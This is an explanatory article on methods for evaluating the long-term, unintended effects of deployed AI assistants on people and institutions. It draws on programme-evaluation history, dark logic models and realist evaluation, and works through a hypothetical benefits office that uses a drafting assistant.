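# Evaluating the unintended downstream effects of deployed AI assistants

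## What downstream effects are and why tests before release miss them

An AI assistant is software, usually built on a large language model, that people use for answers, advice, company or work. It is deployed once people outside the developer's test team use it and act on what it produces. Its downstream effects are the changes in people or institutions that follow from its use, as distinct from the quality of its output. Before deployment, developers mostly test the quality of single answers, but some downstream effects appear only after months of use, or in places no developer watches, such as schools, courts and labour markets.

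Suppose an assistant drafts replies for a town's housing office. A draft is good if it states the rules correctly and politely, but good drafts can lead to very different outcomes over the following year. The clerk who sends them may learn the rules from them, or forget the ones he knew. The office may clear its backlog, or face more appeals because nobody read the drafts closely. Residents who write poorly may get a fairer hearing than before.

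*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) sorts such effects by order. First-order effects are the system's immediate outputs. Second-order effects are longer-term impacts that may follow from deployment, and third-order effects are broader changes that may result from AI's role in society. The distinction between the last two is loose (the paper's abstract counts workforce transformation as second-order), and downstream effects include both. The paper also matches each order to a method. Benchmarking, which is running a model on a fixed set of tasks and scoring the results, can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer. Programme evaluation is the method for finding out whether assistants improve the quality of people's work.

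Programme evaluation is the branch of applied social research that studies whether a job-training scheme, a new curriculum or a public health campaign changed anything for the people it reached, by how much, and why. Evaluators often begin with a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which they expect the programme to produce its outcomes. Deploying an AI assistant is similar, because somebody introduces it into a population expecting certain results, and it may produce others as well.

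### What a benchmark leaves out

Benchmarks are cheap and repeatable, and evaluators can use them to compare many systems on the same tasks before anyone is harmed. But they miss slow effects for three reasons.

A benchmark scores an assistant's outputs but doesn't measure their effects. Suppose a pupil pastes each week's algebra homework into an assistant and gets correct solutions. The assistant would get full marks on an accuracy test whether the pupil studies the solutions or copies them out.

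A benchmark also covers one session, and often a single exchange. Schwartz and colleagues observe that most benchmarks for generative AI score independent pairs of query and response. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this misses with the example of a user who raises signs of depression ten times. Within one conversation, that may be curiosity or an exploratory talk about the subject. Spread over ten weekly sessions, the same ten signals may point to a person at higher risk, even though the amount of text is about the same. A longer test conversation would not capture this difference, because it adds turns but not weeks, and the user's circumstances and goals also change over weeks.

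The third reason is that a benchmark covers one user at a time. A job applicant who writes a cover letter with an assistant may win an interview. If all two hundred applicants use an assistant, the employer can learn little from the letters, and an applicant who writes well unaided loses an advantage. A test that scores each letter separately would record two hundred improvements and miss both of these effects.

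Better tests before release could narrow some of these gaps. Developers can run trials with volunteers, but an effect that takes a year to develop needs a year-long trial, and a few hundred volunteers cannot reproduce a labour market in which most applicants have the tool. Developers can also simulate users with a second language model, which avoids exposing real people to harmful behaviour. Mitchell and colleagues list three limits of this approach: most simulators cover only a few sessions, the simulated lives become unrealistic over longer periods, and a simulation cannot reveal risks absent from the model's training data.

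Mitchell and colleagues propose moving evaluation from single sessions to long-term measurement. They define longitudinal effects as impacts that grow stronger, or only appear, as people interact with a model over a longer period. They group the risks as socio-affective (loneliness, emotional dependence), cognitive (loss of skill), epistemic (shifts in belief) and clinical. Psychological testing of language models often gives the model a questionnaire designed for people. Mitchell and colleagues would instead treat the model as an intervention, give the questionnaires to its users at intervals, and use the results alongside records of their conversations. *Long-term Measurements* and *Reality Check* both argue for a research programme and report no new measurements, so they establish that the gap exists but not how large the missed effects are.

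### Unintended and unanticipated effects

The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about the "unanticipated" consequences of social action, and later writers took his paper as the starting point for work on "unintended" ones. Frank de Zwart argued that the two words differ in a 2015 article on consequences that are unintended but not unanticipated. An effect is unintended if it was not part of the purpose, and unanticipated if nobody expected it. A company that gives its support staff an assistant to shorten calls may know that it will hire fewer junior staff as a result, which is an unintended but anticipated effect. If customers start calling the support line in the evenings for companionship, that effect is probably neither intended nor anticipated.

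When planning a study, evaluators can choose measures for the effects they anticipate, but they need some form of open-ended search to find any others.

Unintended effects can be benefits as well as harms, and *Evaluating unintended consequences*, which reports a workshop with 14 policymakers and evaluators, counts both. In one case from the workshop, a police force made more roadside stops to reduce driving under the influence of drugs. The stops also led to more arrests of organised criminals, which was an unintended benefit, but the extra arrests gave the public the impression that crime was rising. The workshop's discussion still drifted towards harms, which participants felt more urgency to avoid. To judge the overall effect, an evaluation needs to record unintended benefits as well as harms and the intended benefit.

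### The counterfactual and what random assignment buys

An assistant's effect on a person is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) is their outcome over the same period without it. Only one of these outcomes occurs, and the other is called the counterfactual. Each study needs to specify what "without it" means, since the alternative might be no help at all, a search engine, a human tutor or last year's version of the same product.

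The table shows the final exam marks of six invented pupils, who sit the exam without help. It lists both outcomes for each pupil, which is impossible in a real study.

| Pupil | Y(1), used the assistant all term | Y(0), did not | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 84 | −4 |
| B | 76 | 81 | −5 |
| C | 72 | 78 | −6 |
| D | 58 | 60 | −2 |
| E | 53 | 57 | −4 |
| F | 51 | 54 | −3 |

The assistant lowers every pupil's mark, by 4 points on average. Suppose pupils choose whether to use it, and only the three strongest, A, B and C, do. Users then average 76 and non-users 57, so the assistant seems to add 19 points. That figure is the sum of the true effect on the users, −5, and the 24-point gap that would have separated the two groups anyway (81 against 57). Researchers call this gap selection bias, and collecting data on more pupils who choose in the same way does not reduce it.

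Random assignment removes this bias. If a coin toss or a computer decides which pupils get the assistant, strong and weak pupils are equally likely to land in either group, and so are pupils who differ in ways nobody measured. The difference between the groups, averaged over all 20 ways of choosing three pupils from the six, is exactly −4. A single draw can still mislead, since one of the 20 picks A, B and C and gives the false +19 again. Larger groups make such a misleading result much less likely. With 325 pupils in each group and the same spread of marks, the standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so an effect of −4 stands out clearly.

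Even when a study assigns participants at random, it can measure the wrong outcome, participants can drop out, and one pupil's use of an AI assistant can affect another's marks.

### The Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study

In one of the earliest randomised experiments on a social programme, satisfaction with the programme and a comparison with a control group led to different conclusions. Richard Clarke Cabot, a Harvard physician and professor of social ethics, founded the study in 1935 to test whether sustained friendship with an adult could keep boys out of crime. *Cohort Profile* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2022) describes the design. A committee recruited 650 boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class areas of Cambridge and Somerville, Massachusetts, with similar numbers of "average" and "difficult" boys. Psychologists rated each boy on 142 variables and formed 325 matched pairs. A coin toss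 then assigned one boy in each pair to the programme and the other to a control group that received no special services. Cabot had first planned to rely on matching alone, but he added the coin toss because he thought matching was insufficient.

The programme ran from June 1939 to the end of 1945. Wartime shortages forced the staff to cut the sample to 253 pairs in 1942. When they dropped a treated boy, they also dropped his match. Counsellors visited each boy about twice a month for an average of five and a half years. According to the US Justice Department's abstract of *Consideration of Some Effects of a Counseling Program* (McCord, 1981), over half of the treated boys had academic tutoring, more than 100 received medical or psychiatric attention, and almost half went to summer camp.

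The first follow-up, in 1948, found no benefit. Of the original 325 boys in each group, 96 treated boys and 92 controls had appeared in court. The second, in 1956, compared the 253 pairs and again found no significant difference. 107 treated men and 95 controls had been convicted of a serious crime, and rates of alcoholism were similar. The criminologist Joan McCord, who had worked on the second follow-up, then traced the men in middle age. Her first results, published in 1978, showed harm. According to Welsh and colleagues, the treated men were significantly more likely to show symptoms of alcoholism or signs of mental illness, to have a stress-related disorder, to hold lower-prestige jobs and find their work unsatisfying, and to die before 35. Treated men with a conviction were also more likely than convicted controls to have a second.

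The differences were modest, and popular retellings tend to inflate them. Ring (1995) reports in *Is Counselling Useful?* that 72 treated men and 67 controls had a juvenile record, and that 49 and 42 had committed serious crimes as adults. Slightly fewer treated men than controls had committed minor crimes as adults (119 against 126). The clearest gap is in McCord's 1981 analysis, which combined conviction for a serious ("index") crime, death before 35 and a diagnosis of alcoholism, schizophrenia or manic depression. At least one of these applied to 42% of the treated men and 32% of the controls. With roughly 250 men in each group, a 95% confidence interval for that ten-point difference runs from about 2 to 18 points, ignoring the pairing of treated men with controls.

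There are reasons to be cautious about the finding of harm. McCord's 1978 analysis did not use the matched pairs, though the 1981 one did. Welsh and colleagues also cite a re-examination of the starting data, which found small differences in the controls' favour on 19 of 20 variables, so the coin toss may have left the treated group slightly worse off at the start. The excess of early deaths also did not last. *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* (Welsh, Zane and colleagues, 2019) traced the men 72 years after the programme and found that the risk of having died was 1.05 times as high in the treated group (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11).

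It is also unclear why the programme would have done harm. McCord first proposed that it raised the boys' expectations without giving them the means to fulfil those expectations, and later that summer camps let troubled boys teach one another to misbehave. But counsellors chose which boys went to camp, so the camp result could be due to selection bias of the kind in the table. The evidence that the programme failed to prevent crime is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

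According to Ring, about two thirds of the treated men felt that the programme had helped them. McCord's son, who helped to trace the men, recalled in Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* that some called it "one of the best things that happened in my life". They may have been right about the kindness they received, but each man knew only his Y(1). To say that the programme had improved his life, he had to guess how his life would have gone without it. The control group provides evidence of how accurate those guesses were. In addition, 48 of the men had died by 1976 and could not give an opinion.

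A user who rates an assistant's answer is in an even weaker position, because the rating usually comes within moments and concerns one reply. Such ratings measure whether people like a product and may keep using it. They contain no information about Y(0), and collecting millions of them instead of a hundred does not fill that gap.

The length of follow-up also mattered. An evaluator who stopped in 1948 or 1956 would have called the programme useless but harmless. The conclusion changed partly because later follow-ups measured more outcomes. The first covered only crime, the second added alcohol abuse, and the third added physical and mental health, work and early death. McCord's follow-up after thirty years would also have found no significant difference if it had measured only the number of men with a criminal record.

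## Mapping the ways an assistant could change people and institutions

Like McCord, evaluators of an AI assistant have to choose which outcomes to measure, and they have to choose some of them before launch. Once an office has used an assistant for a year, nobody can record how carefully its staff checked their work before the assistant arrived. Evaluators therefore start by mapping the ways the assistant could change people and institutions, and choose their measures from that map.

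### The parts of a theory of change

The map usually begins as a theory of change. The standard version, set out in the UK government's evaluation manual, the *Magenta Book* (2026), has four stages. Inputs are the resources and activities that go into a programme, and outputs are what it delivers. Outcomes are the early and medium-term results, and impacts are the long-term ones. If a school gives its pupils a maths assistant, the licences and the teachers' training are inputs and the tutoring sessions are outputs. More practice between lessons is an outcome, and better exam marks two years later are an impact.

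These stages need a mechanism to explain why one should lead to the next, for example that pupils who get a hint at once keep trying instead of giving up. Realist evaluators also tie each mechanism to the contexts in which it operates. Each link rests on assumptions, such as that pupils ask for hints and not for answers. Evaluators note how good the evidence is for each assumption and use those with the weakest evidence to help decide what the study should examine.

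The *Magenta Book* also suggests a "negative programme theory", which lists the reasons why each step might not happen. Those failures would make a programme useless, but a programme could also leave people worse off, so evaluators need to list these risks separately. In the school, pupils might copy answers and learn less than they would have from a textbook.

### Why the unintended effects of AI are hard to list

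The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, last updated in July 2025, gives three reasons why evaluators may struggle to map the risks. First, developers often cannot explain why a system produces a particular answer, and a system may pursue its objective in ways nobody wanted, such as repeating biases in its training data. Second, it is hard to predict how people will use an assistant, since some trust it too much and others ignore it even when it is accurate. Third, there are few earlier evaluations to learn from.

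The government's main remedy is to involve more people in drawing up the theory of change, including the developers, the team introducing the tool and its end users. They can hold a "pre-mortem", in which they assume the project has failed and suggest plausible reasons. Evaluators can also use the results of red-teaming, in which expert users try to make the system misbehave, and set up automated monitoring to detect early signs of trouble. Red-teaming mostly reveals faults in outputs. A pre-mortem can also identify later effects, such as what happens to junior staff, but only if a participant thinks of them. Monitoring continues after launch but covers only what the system records.

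Evaluators can foresee a harm and still measure it badly, as in one of the invented cases in the UK government's guidance. An AI system flags grant applications that may be fraudulent, and grant officers decide whether to reject them. The evaluators foresee that officers may rely too much on the flags and reject honest applicants. They cannot observe directly who was honest, so they use the share of rejected applicants who win an appeal. Two groups of officers, one with the system and one without it, each assess about 20,000 applications. The group with the system rejects 10% and the other group rejects 5%, with no difference in the rate of successful appeals. The UK government concludes that the extra rejections did not come at the expense of legitimate applications.

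That conclusion does not follow, because the rate is a share of rejections, and rejections have doubled from 1,000 to 2,000. If 4% of rejected applicants win an appeal in both groups, 80 people were wrongly rejected with the system and 40 without it. Dividing successful appeals by all applications would have shown the increase, from 0.2% to 0.4%. Neither figure counts honest applicants who were rejected but never appealed.

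### Dark logic models

The Young People's Development Programme ran in England from 2004 to 2007. The Department of Health paid 27 youth projects to offer mentoring, sport, arts and education about sex and drugs to 13- to 15-year-olds who professionals thought were at risk of teenage pregnancy, drug misuse or exclusion from school. In *Health outcomes of youth development programme in England*, Wiggins, Bonell and colleagues compared participants with young people at 27 similar sites. After 18 months, 16% of the young women in the programme reported a pregnancy, compared with 6% in the comparison group. When the researchers adjusted for differences at the start, the odds of pregnancy were 3.55 times as high in the programme group (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 9.50).

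The programme may not have caused all of that gap. The government had already chosen the projects by competitive tender, so the researchers could not assign sites at random, and some comparison sites were projects that had bid and lost. In both groups, fewer than half of the young people eligible for the final questionnaire completed it. But the gap remained when the researchers gave more weight to participants who resembled the dropouts. As in Cambridge and Somerville, most participants, staff and parents rated the programme highly.

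The result surprised the evaluators, who had no prior hypothesis about how such a programme could do harm and so had not collected the data to test one. Several projects had struggled to meet their recruitment and attendance targets, and had responded by taking disaffected pupils from schools during the school day. In *'Dark logic'*, Bonell, Jamal and colleagues (2014) argue that evaluators should draw up a second theory of change, for harm, before the study begins. This "dark logic model" covers paradoxical effects, in which a programme worsens the problem it was meant to reduce, and harmful externalities, in which it damages something else. Bonell and colleagues propose three steps and apply each to the youth programme in retrospect.

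1. Evaluators consider how people might respond to the rules, targets and resources around the programme. Here they could have predicted that projects under pressure to fill places would recruit through schools. Pupils who had to miss lessons to attend might then feel that adults had labelled them as troublemakers, and behave accordingly.
2. They compare the programme with similar ones that helped and similar ones that did harm. The Carrera programme in New York, which had reported fewer pregnancies among young women, did not select teenagers for risky behaviour. Some programmes that did select them had made matters worse, because the teenagers encouraged one another.
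3. They consult people who know the local conditions. Project managers might have told them that staff were anxious about the targets, and that many saw the programme mainly as a way to fund work they were already doing.

Bonell and colleagues also read 43 study protocols from the main British funder of public health evaluations to see how common such planning was. Fourteen did not mention harm, and 17 considered it only as a worsening of the outcomes the programme was meant to improve. One planned to study how harm might come about. Researchers have since drawn dark logic models for other services, including home-based hospital care in *Hospital at home (virtual wards)*.

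### Checklists of harm and local concerns

A team that starts without a checklist will tend to list the harms it already worries about. A checklist can widen the search. *Adverse effects of public health interventions*, by Lorenc and Oliver, distinguishes five types of harm. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Type of harm | Example from public health | Possible equivalent for an AI assistant |
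|---|---|---|
| Direct | Sports programmes lead to more injuries | People who draft everything with an assistant write worse without it |
| Psychological | False alarms from screening cause stress | A symptom checker makes healthy users anxious |
| Equity | Anti-smoking campaigns in the media widen health inequalities | Pupils with good study habits gain most from a tutoring assistant |
| Group and social | Group work with troubled teenagers reinforces bad behaviour | Teachers suspect any pupil who writes well of cheating |
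| Opportunity cost | An ineffective scheme uses up money that a better one needed | A school buys licences instead of paying a tutor |

An improvement in the average can hide an equity harm. *Locating and testing the healthy context paradox* describes how an anti-bullying programme could improve average health in a school but worsen it for the pupils who are still bullied.

In *Development of an overarching framework*, Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024) built a longer list from 18 conceptual papers and 15 systematic reviews. Its eight domains are health, the health system, human rights, acceptability and adherence, equality and equity, social and institutional effects, economic effects and the environment. A second list covers eight mechanisms, such as changes in social norms or market incentives. The framework also allows for benefits, such as the time women and children save when piped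 water means they no longer have to fetch it, and for chains in which one unintended effect causes another. Stratil and colleagues leave out opportunity costs because estimating them takes many assumptions about a world without the programme. A school deciding whether to buy an assistant or hire a tutor would have to add them.

Both lists come from public health, and neither has a category for over-reliance on a machine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, sorts harms by where they first arise: in the system's output, in people's interaction with it (including over-reliance), or in wider systems such as labour markets. Evaluators can go through a theory of change three times, looking for one kind of harm each time.

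Lorenc and Oliver themselves doubt that ticking boxes on a general list would do much good. The trial protocol *Communities in charge of alcohol (CICA)* uses such a list more carefully. Its researchers took a version of the five types of harm and used one of the three steps from *'Dark logic'* to think through each possible harm.

An entry such as "over-reliance" is still too vague to measure. In *CIRCLE*, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) propose a six-stage process for turning local concerns into measures, and illustrate it with a classroom chatbot. Teachers, school leaders and the community first say what worries them, and evaluators define one worry more precisely, in this case that teachers and pupils might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. The evaluators look for behaviour that would reveal this, such as how often a teacher checks whether a quiz written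 by the chatbot covers the required material. They collect those observations, along with pupils' quiz results and chat transcripts, in trials that also include people who don't use AI. In the last stages they discuss the findings with the school and keep monitoring. Schwartz and colleagues report no results from a real classroom, and they acknowledge that the process is slower and more expensive than automated tests and that many teams may be unable to carry it out alone.

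### An invented example: a benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office decides 3,000 claims a month. It gives its caseworkers an assistant that reads each claim, drafts a decision and writes the letter, which a caseworker then checks and signs. The office intends this to get claimants correct decisions sooner. The plan assumes that caseworkers do better work with such help, and some evidence supports this. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped benefits caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

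The map below shows the intended path, two paths to harm and one unintended benefit. The delays are guesses that the evaluators would write down in advance. In a "blind re-check", experienced staff decide a random sample of claims again without seeing the draft or the first decision.

| Path | Link | Indicator | Expected delay | Data source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Caseworkers use the drafts | Share of decisions that start from a draft | Weeks | Assistant's logs |
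| Intended | Each claim takes less time | Median staff minutes per claim | 1–2 months | Case-management system |
| Intended | Claimants get correct decisions sooner | Median days to a decision; share of wrong decisions | 3–6 months | Case records; blind re-check |
| Intended | Fewer claimants fall into debt | Share of claimants behind with rent | 1 year or more | Survey of claimants |
| Harm: less checking | Caseworkers come to trust the drafts and check less | Share of drafts they sign without opening the evidence | 2–6 months | Case-management system |
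| Harm: less checking | The same error recurs in many claims | Wrong decisions per 1,000, by type of error | 3–9 months | Blind re-check |
| Harm: less checking | Claimants lose money they are owed | Value of underpayments per 1,000 decisions | 3–12 months | Blind re-check; payment records |
| Harm: longer appeals | Claimants write appeals with their own assistants | Median length of an appeal; claimants' reported use | Already under way | Appeal files; survey of claimants |
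| Harm: longer appeals | Each appeal takes longer to decide | Staff hours per appeal | 1–6 months | Appeal unit's time records |
| Harm: longer appeals | A backlog builds up | Open appeals; median wait | 6–18 months | Appeal unit's records |
| Unintended benefit | Drafts mention other benefits that a claimant may qualify for | Share of letters that name one | Weeks | Archive of letters |
| Unintended benefit | Claimants apply and receive them | New awards per 1,000 claimants | 2–6 months | Payment records |

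The delays matter because the assistant may reduce errors at first and increase them later. Suppose that caseworkers got 2% of decisions wrong before the assistant arrived, or 60 a month, and that 4% of its drafts are wrong. At first they catch three quarters of the bad drafts, which leaves 30 wrong decisions a month, and an evaluation that ended in the second month would show only this improvement. After months of mostly correct drafts they catch only a quarter, and the number rises to 90, even though the drafts are no worse. If *e* is the share of drafts that are wrong and *c* is the share of those that caseworkers catch, the share of wrong decisions is *e*(1 − *c*). In this office the assistant causes more errors than it prevents once *c* falls below one half.

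A proper re-check takes a lot of work. Staff would have to re-check about 770 claims from each period to have an 80% chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 3% at the 5% significance level, and about 3,800 from each to tell 2% from 3%. Sorting the errors by type also helps, because a person's mistakes tend to vary, while an assistant that misreads the rule on self-employed parents may make the same mistake on all their claims.

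Backlogs can also build up suddenly. *Due Process on Hold* models access to benefits as a queue and treats a new tool as a change in quantities such as the time each case takes. In the simplest queueing model, the average number of open cases is ρ/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the number of cases arriving divided by the number staff could handle. If the appeal unit receives 90 appeals a month and could decide 100, it has 9 open on average. If each appeal takes 5% longer to decide, the average rises to 17, and at 10% it reaches 99. At 12% the unit can no longer keep up, and the backlog grows without limit. The evaluators should therefore track hours per appeal, which will rise gradually before the waiting time jumps.

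Only the re-check measures caseworkers' accuracy separately, because in this office both harm paths would raise the number of successful appeals. If claimants with assistants appeal more often and argue better, more of them will win even if caseworkers are as accurate as before. Some of that increase would be a benefit, because people who could not have written an appeal would now get what they were owed. Appeals data may still be easier to get than a re-check, and it can be good. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses California's public registry of appeal decisions on food benefits, which records the agency's reasons, the claimant's grounds and the outcome of each case.

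The paths also need different counterfactuals. Claimants can use their own assistants whether or not the caseworkers have one, so offices with and without a caseworker assistant both receive the longer appeals. Comparing two such offices would miss most of the effect of claimants' assistants. Comparing the same office before and after the launch might lead evaluators to attribute all of that effect to the caseworkers' assistant.

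### What a map misses and what a long list costs

A map of possible effects includes only those its makers can imagine. The main demonstration of dark logic models does little to show how serious this limit is, because Bonell and colleagues already knew which harm they were explaining. Finding a path to a known result is much easier than picking the right path out of fifty in advance. Bonell and colleagues accept that the model will miss some harms, and recommend open-ended interviews alongside it.

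*RiskLens* (2026) describes several software tools that can add ideas about possible harms, including AHA!, which uses language models to suggest how a system's failures could harm different groups of people, and Farsight, which finds reports of past incidents that resemble a developer's project. Incident reports miss some harms, because somebody has to notice a harm and connect it with the system before reporting it. A gradual decline in checking at a benefits office, for example, might never be reported. Other methods, such as outcome harvesting, start from changes that have already happened and work backwards.

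Adding outcomes to the map also raises the chance of a false positive. If an assistant has no effect and evaluators test *k* independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^*k*, which is 26% for six outcomes and 64% for twenty. The youth-programme study had about 30 outcome measures across two follow-ups, so one or two statistically significant differences would be unsurprising even if the programme had done nothing. The pregnancy result deserves more weight than the others because pregnancy was a stated target of the programme and the researchers based their sample size on it. The truancy finding, which was significant only at the first follow-up, is much weaker.

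Evaluators can limit false positives by choosing a few primary paths in advance. The *Magenta Book* recommends grouping a long list of questions under about six or seven main ones. Blumenau, Nila and Rigterink's *Transparency in Government Evaluation Research (T I G E R)* advises evaluators to finish, time-stamp and archive their plan before they collect or analyse data, and to publish it where the stakes justify the effort. This makes it harder to report only favourable outcomes or to present an idea that came from the data as the original hypothesis. Evaluators can still change the plan, as long as they record each change and the reason for it.

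The benefits office might register three primary outcomes: the share of wrong decisions in the re-check, the median wait for a decision and the staff hours per appeal. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, the evaluators can set the threshold for each outcome at 0.05 divided by the number of primary outcomes. To keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, they then need about a third more cases with three outcomes than with one, and about 90% more with twenty. They should choose primary outcomes by how large and how likely the harm or benefit is, rather than by ease of measurement, which would favor outcomes such as use of the assistant.

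Everything else on the map is exploratory, so a striking result there is a reason for another study and not yet a finding. Managers might use that label to dismiss a real harm. Wiggins and colleagues responded to their own uncertain result by recommending that any further programmes of this kind in the UK run only within randomised trials. Similarly, if an exploratory analysis suggested that claimants who speak little English were getting more wrong decisions, the benefits office could choose by lottery which teams get the assistant next and make the error rate for those claimants a primary outcome.

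## Explaining for whom and under what conditions an effect occurs

A lottery at the benefits office could show that the assistant raises the error rate for claimants who speak little English, but it would not show why. The assistant might misread translated documents, or caseworkers might find these claims tiring and sign the drafts without reading them. These problems need different remedies. Realist evaluation is a method for finding such explanations. Evaluators try to establish for whom a programme works, under what conditions, and through what changes in people's thinking and behaviour.

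### How an average can hide opposite effects

Suppose an assistant raises the test scores of half its users by 0.2 standard deviations and lowers the scores of the other half by the same amount. An increase of that size would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The average effect is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0, so even a perfectly run randomised trial would find none, although the assistant changed every user's score.

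The spread of scores gives little indication that some users gain while others lose. If the gains and losses are unrelated to how well users would have scored anyway, the standard deviation among users rises only from 1 to about 1.02. Researchers therefore need to know which characteristic separates the half that gains from the half that loses, and compare users with non-users within each group. The average effect also poorly predicts the effect in other places. In a school where 80% of pupils are in the group that loses, the same assistant would lower the average score by 0.12.

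Detecting such differences can take many more people than detecting an average effect. A trial needs about 785 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 at the 5% significance level. The same number is enough to detect the gap of 0.4 between the two halves here. But if one half gained 0.3 and the other 0.1, detecting the gap of 0.2 would take about 3,140 people. Few studies can recruit enough people to test a long list of characteristics, so evaluators need a reason to pick one.

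In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) call the varied ways people use AI "user entropy" and object that most AI tests treat it as noise to remove. They propose measuring it with large panels of users doing realistic tasks, partly to find out who consistently benefits and who takes on new risks. Breaking down the results by type of user would reveal opposite effects like those above, but evaluators would still need a theory to explain them.

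### Programmes work through people's choices

Ray Pawson and Nick Tilley set out such an approach in *Realistic Evaluation* (1997). They argued that a programme offers people resources, opportunities or constraints, and that its results depend on how people decide to respond to them. Westhorp explains in *Realist impact evaluation* (2014) that realists call this combination of "reasoning and resources" a mechanism. Reasoning here includes emotions and values as well as deliberate thought.

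Realists hold a "generative" view of causation. They try to identify the underlying process that produced an outcome, rather than infer an effect from a comparison of groups, and they expect that process to operate only in suitable conditions. Westhorp compares this to releasing a tennis ball, which falls in air and rises under water. Gravity and buoyancy act on the ball in both places, but the surroundings determine which is stronger.

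Social programmes can also set off competing mechanisms. In another of Westhorp's examples, free schooling encourages poor parents to send their children to school. It may also make parents feel they have no right to question a service they don't pay for, and lead wealthier families to move to private schools.

Pawson and Tilley's best-known example is the use of security cameras in car parks. A camera cannot physically stop anyone breaking into a car, so it can only reduce theft by changing what people do. Police may arrest thieves caught on camera, and other thieves may stay away for fear of arrest. Drivers may feel safer and use the car park more, so more people are around to notice a thief. Signs about the cameras may remind drivers to lock their cars.

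Which of these matters most depends on the car park. If a few thieves commit most of the crime, a handful of arrests could cut it sharply, but the same number of arrests would achieve little against many occasional thieves. A commuter car park that is full all day has no room for extra drivers.

Realists write each explanation as a context-mechanism-outcome configuration. For example, drivers might avoid a half-empty car park because of crime (context). Cameras give them the confidence to park there, and the drivers' presence deters thieves (mechanism), so thefts per parked car fall (outcome). Total thefts could still rise, because there are more cars to break into. Evaluators can look for evidence that distinguishes this explanation from the others. If the cameras work mainly by recording thieves, for instance, theft should fall least in their blind spots.

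Some AI evaluators use a similar idea. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) defines a "linking mechanism" as a plausible path from a system's behaviour, through how people use the system, to an outcome. In one example, a person saves effort by defaulting to the candidates a system ranks highest.

### From a first theory to a revised one

A realist evaluation begins and ends with a theory. BetterEvaluation's *Realist evaluation*, a guide to the method, illustrates the steps with a UK aid programme that helped civil servants and parliamentarians in 12 countries use research evidence. The evaluators drafted an initial theory from their own experience and hunches, then searched the literature for other possible mechanisms. This gave them 19 configurations. They listed features of the programme, such as the length of the training, separately from conditions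 outside its control, such as the trainees' attitudes.

They then chose data to test the configurations. Over three years they interviewed 567 people in six of the countries, revising their questions as the theory changed, and they also used monitoring data and programme documents. After each round they dropped, merged or added configurations, and the final report presented five. According to one, officials are more likely to adopt a new tool for using evidence if it addresses a problem they already recognise and makes their own decisions easier.

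Realists also have their own form of interview, in which the interviewer explains the theory and the participant says where it is right or wrong. At the benefits office, an evaluator might tell a caseworker that staff seem to stop opening the evidence once the drafts have been right for a few months. She might reply that she trusts the drafts no more than before, but that opening a file takes four minutes and her target allows three. The evaluator would then have a new configuration in which workload is the cause.

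This kind of interview can also lead people towards the answer the evaluator expects. In *Clarifying realist analytic and interdisciplinary consensus processes in a complex health intervention*, Rybczynska-Bunt, Weston and colleagues (2021) did not use it with people in prison because of the imbalance of power, and started with open questions instead. A caseworker whose manager commissioned the evaluation may also find it hard to disagree, so evaluators should compare her account with the assistant's logs.

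Most published studies make limited use of these methods. *Methods in realist evaluation* (Renmans and Castellano Pleguezuelo, 2022) examined 166 realist evaluations. Of the 155 that interviewed people individually, only 28 used the realist interview. About a third of all the studies relied on interviews alone. Of the 111 that deliberately selected their interviewees, six gave a theoretical reason.

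The RAMESES II (Realist And Meta-narrative Evidence Syntheses: Evolving Standards) reporting standards are meant to make such choices visible. Authors who follow them describe their initial theory, how they collected and analysed data, and what they concluded about the theory. *Optimising professional support for doctors who experience work performance issues*, for example, follows the standards and traces its initial theory to a literature review, workshops and earlier interviews.

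### Two explanations for missed errors

One harm path on the benefits office's map began with caseworkers who come to trust the drafts and check them less. That is only one possible reason why wrong drafts get through. Evaluators could start with two rival configurations:

- Experienced caseworkers know the rules (context). After months of mostly correct drafts they stop opening the evidence (mechanism), so they miss errors that they would once have caught (outcome).
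- New caseworkers have never decided claims without the assistant (context). They open the evidence but cannot tell when a draft misapplies a rule (mechanism), so they miss errors from their first week (outcome).

Both lead to more wrong decisions, so the office's overall error rate cannot separate them. The observations below can.

| Observation | If experienced staff stop checking | If new staff cannot judge the drafts |
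|---|---|---|
| Share of bad drafts that staff catch | Starts high among experienced staff, then falls | Low among new staff from the start |
| Drafts signed without opening the evidence | Increase among experienced staff | Remain rare among new staff |
| Errors that staff miss | Mostly visible in the evidence, such as a wrong income figure | Mostly misapplied rules, such as the one on self-employed parents |
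| Result of making staff open the evidence | Fewer wrong decisions | Little change |
| Result of a course on the rules | Little change | Fewer wrong decisions |

Both explanations could be true, in which case the office would need both remedies. The evaluators should also track each caseworker over time, because if new staff replace experienced staff, the office's overall catch rate will fall even if no individual has become less careful.

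There may be too few wrong drafts for this comparison. If 4% of drafts are wrong, a blind re-check of 770 claims will include about 31 wrong drafts. Dividing these between experienced and new caseworkers, and again between the two types of error, leaves about eight in each group. The office could instead plant errors in some drafts and have a supervisor intercept those drafts before the letters go out. Assigning the planted errors at random would also help if managers give experienced staff the hardest claims, as they may. But caseworkers who know about the planted errors may check more carefully than usual, so the test could underestimate how many real errors they miss.

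### Realist studies of AI tools

Few realist studies cover AI tools, and none described here follows users of a general-purpose assistant. King, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *What Works Where and How for Uptake and Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, studied tools that help pathologists examine images of tissue. They searched 1,433 records, kept 101 documents and derived four configurations.

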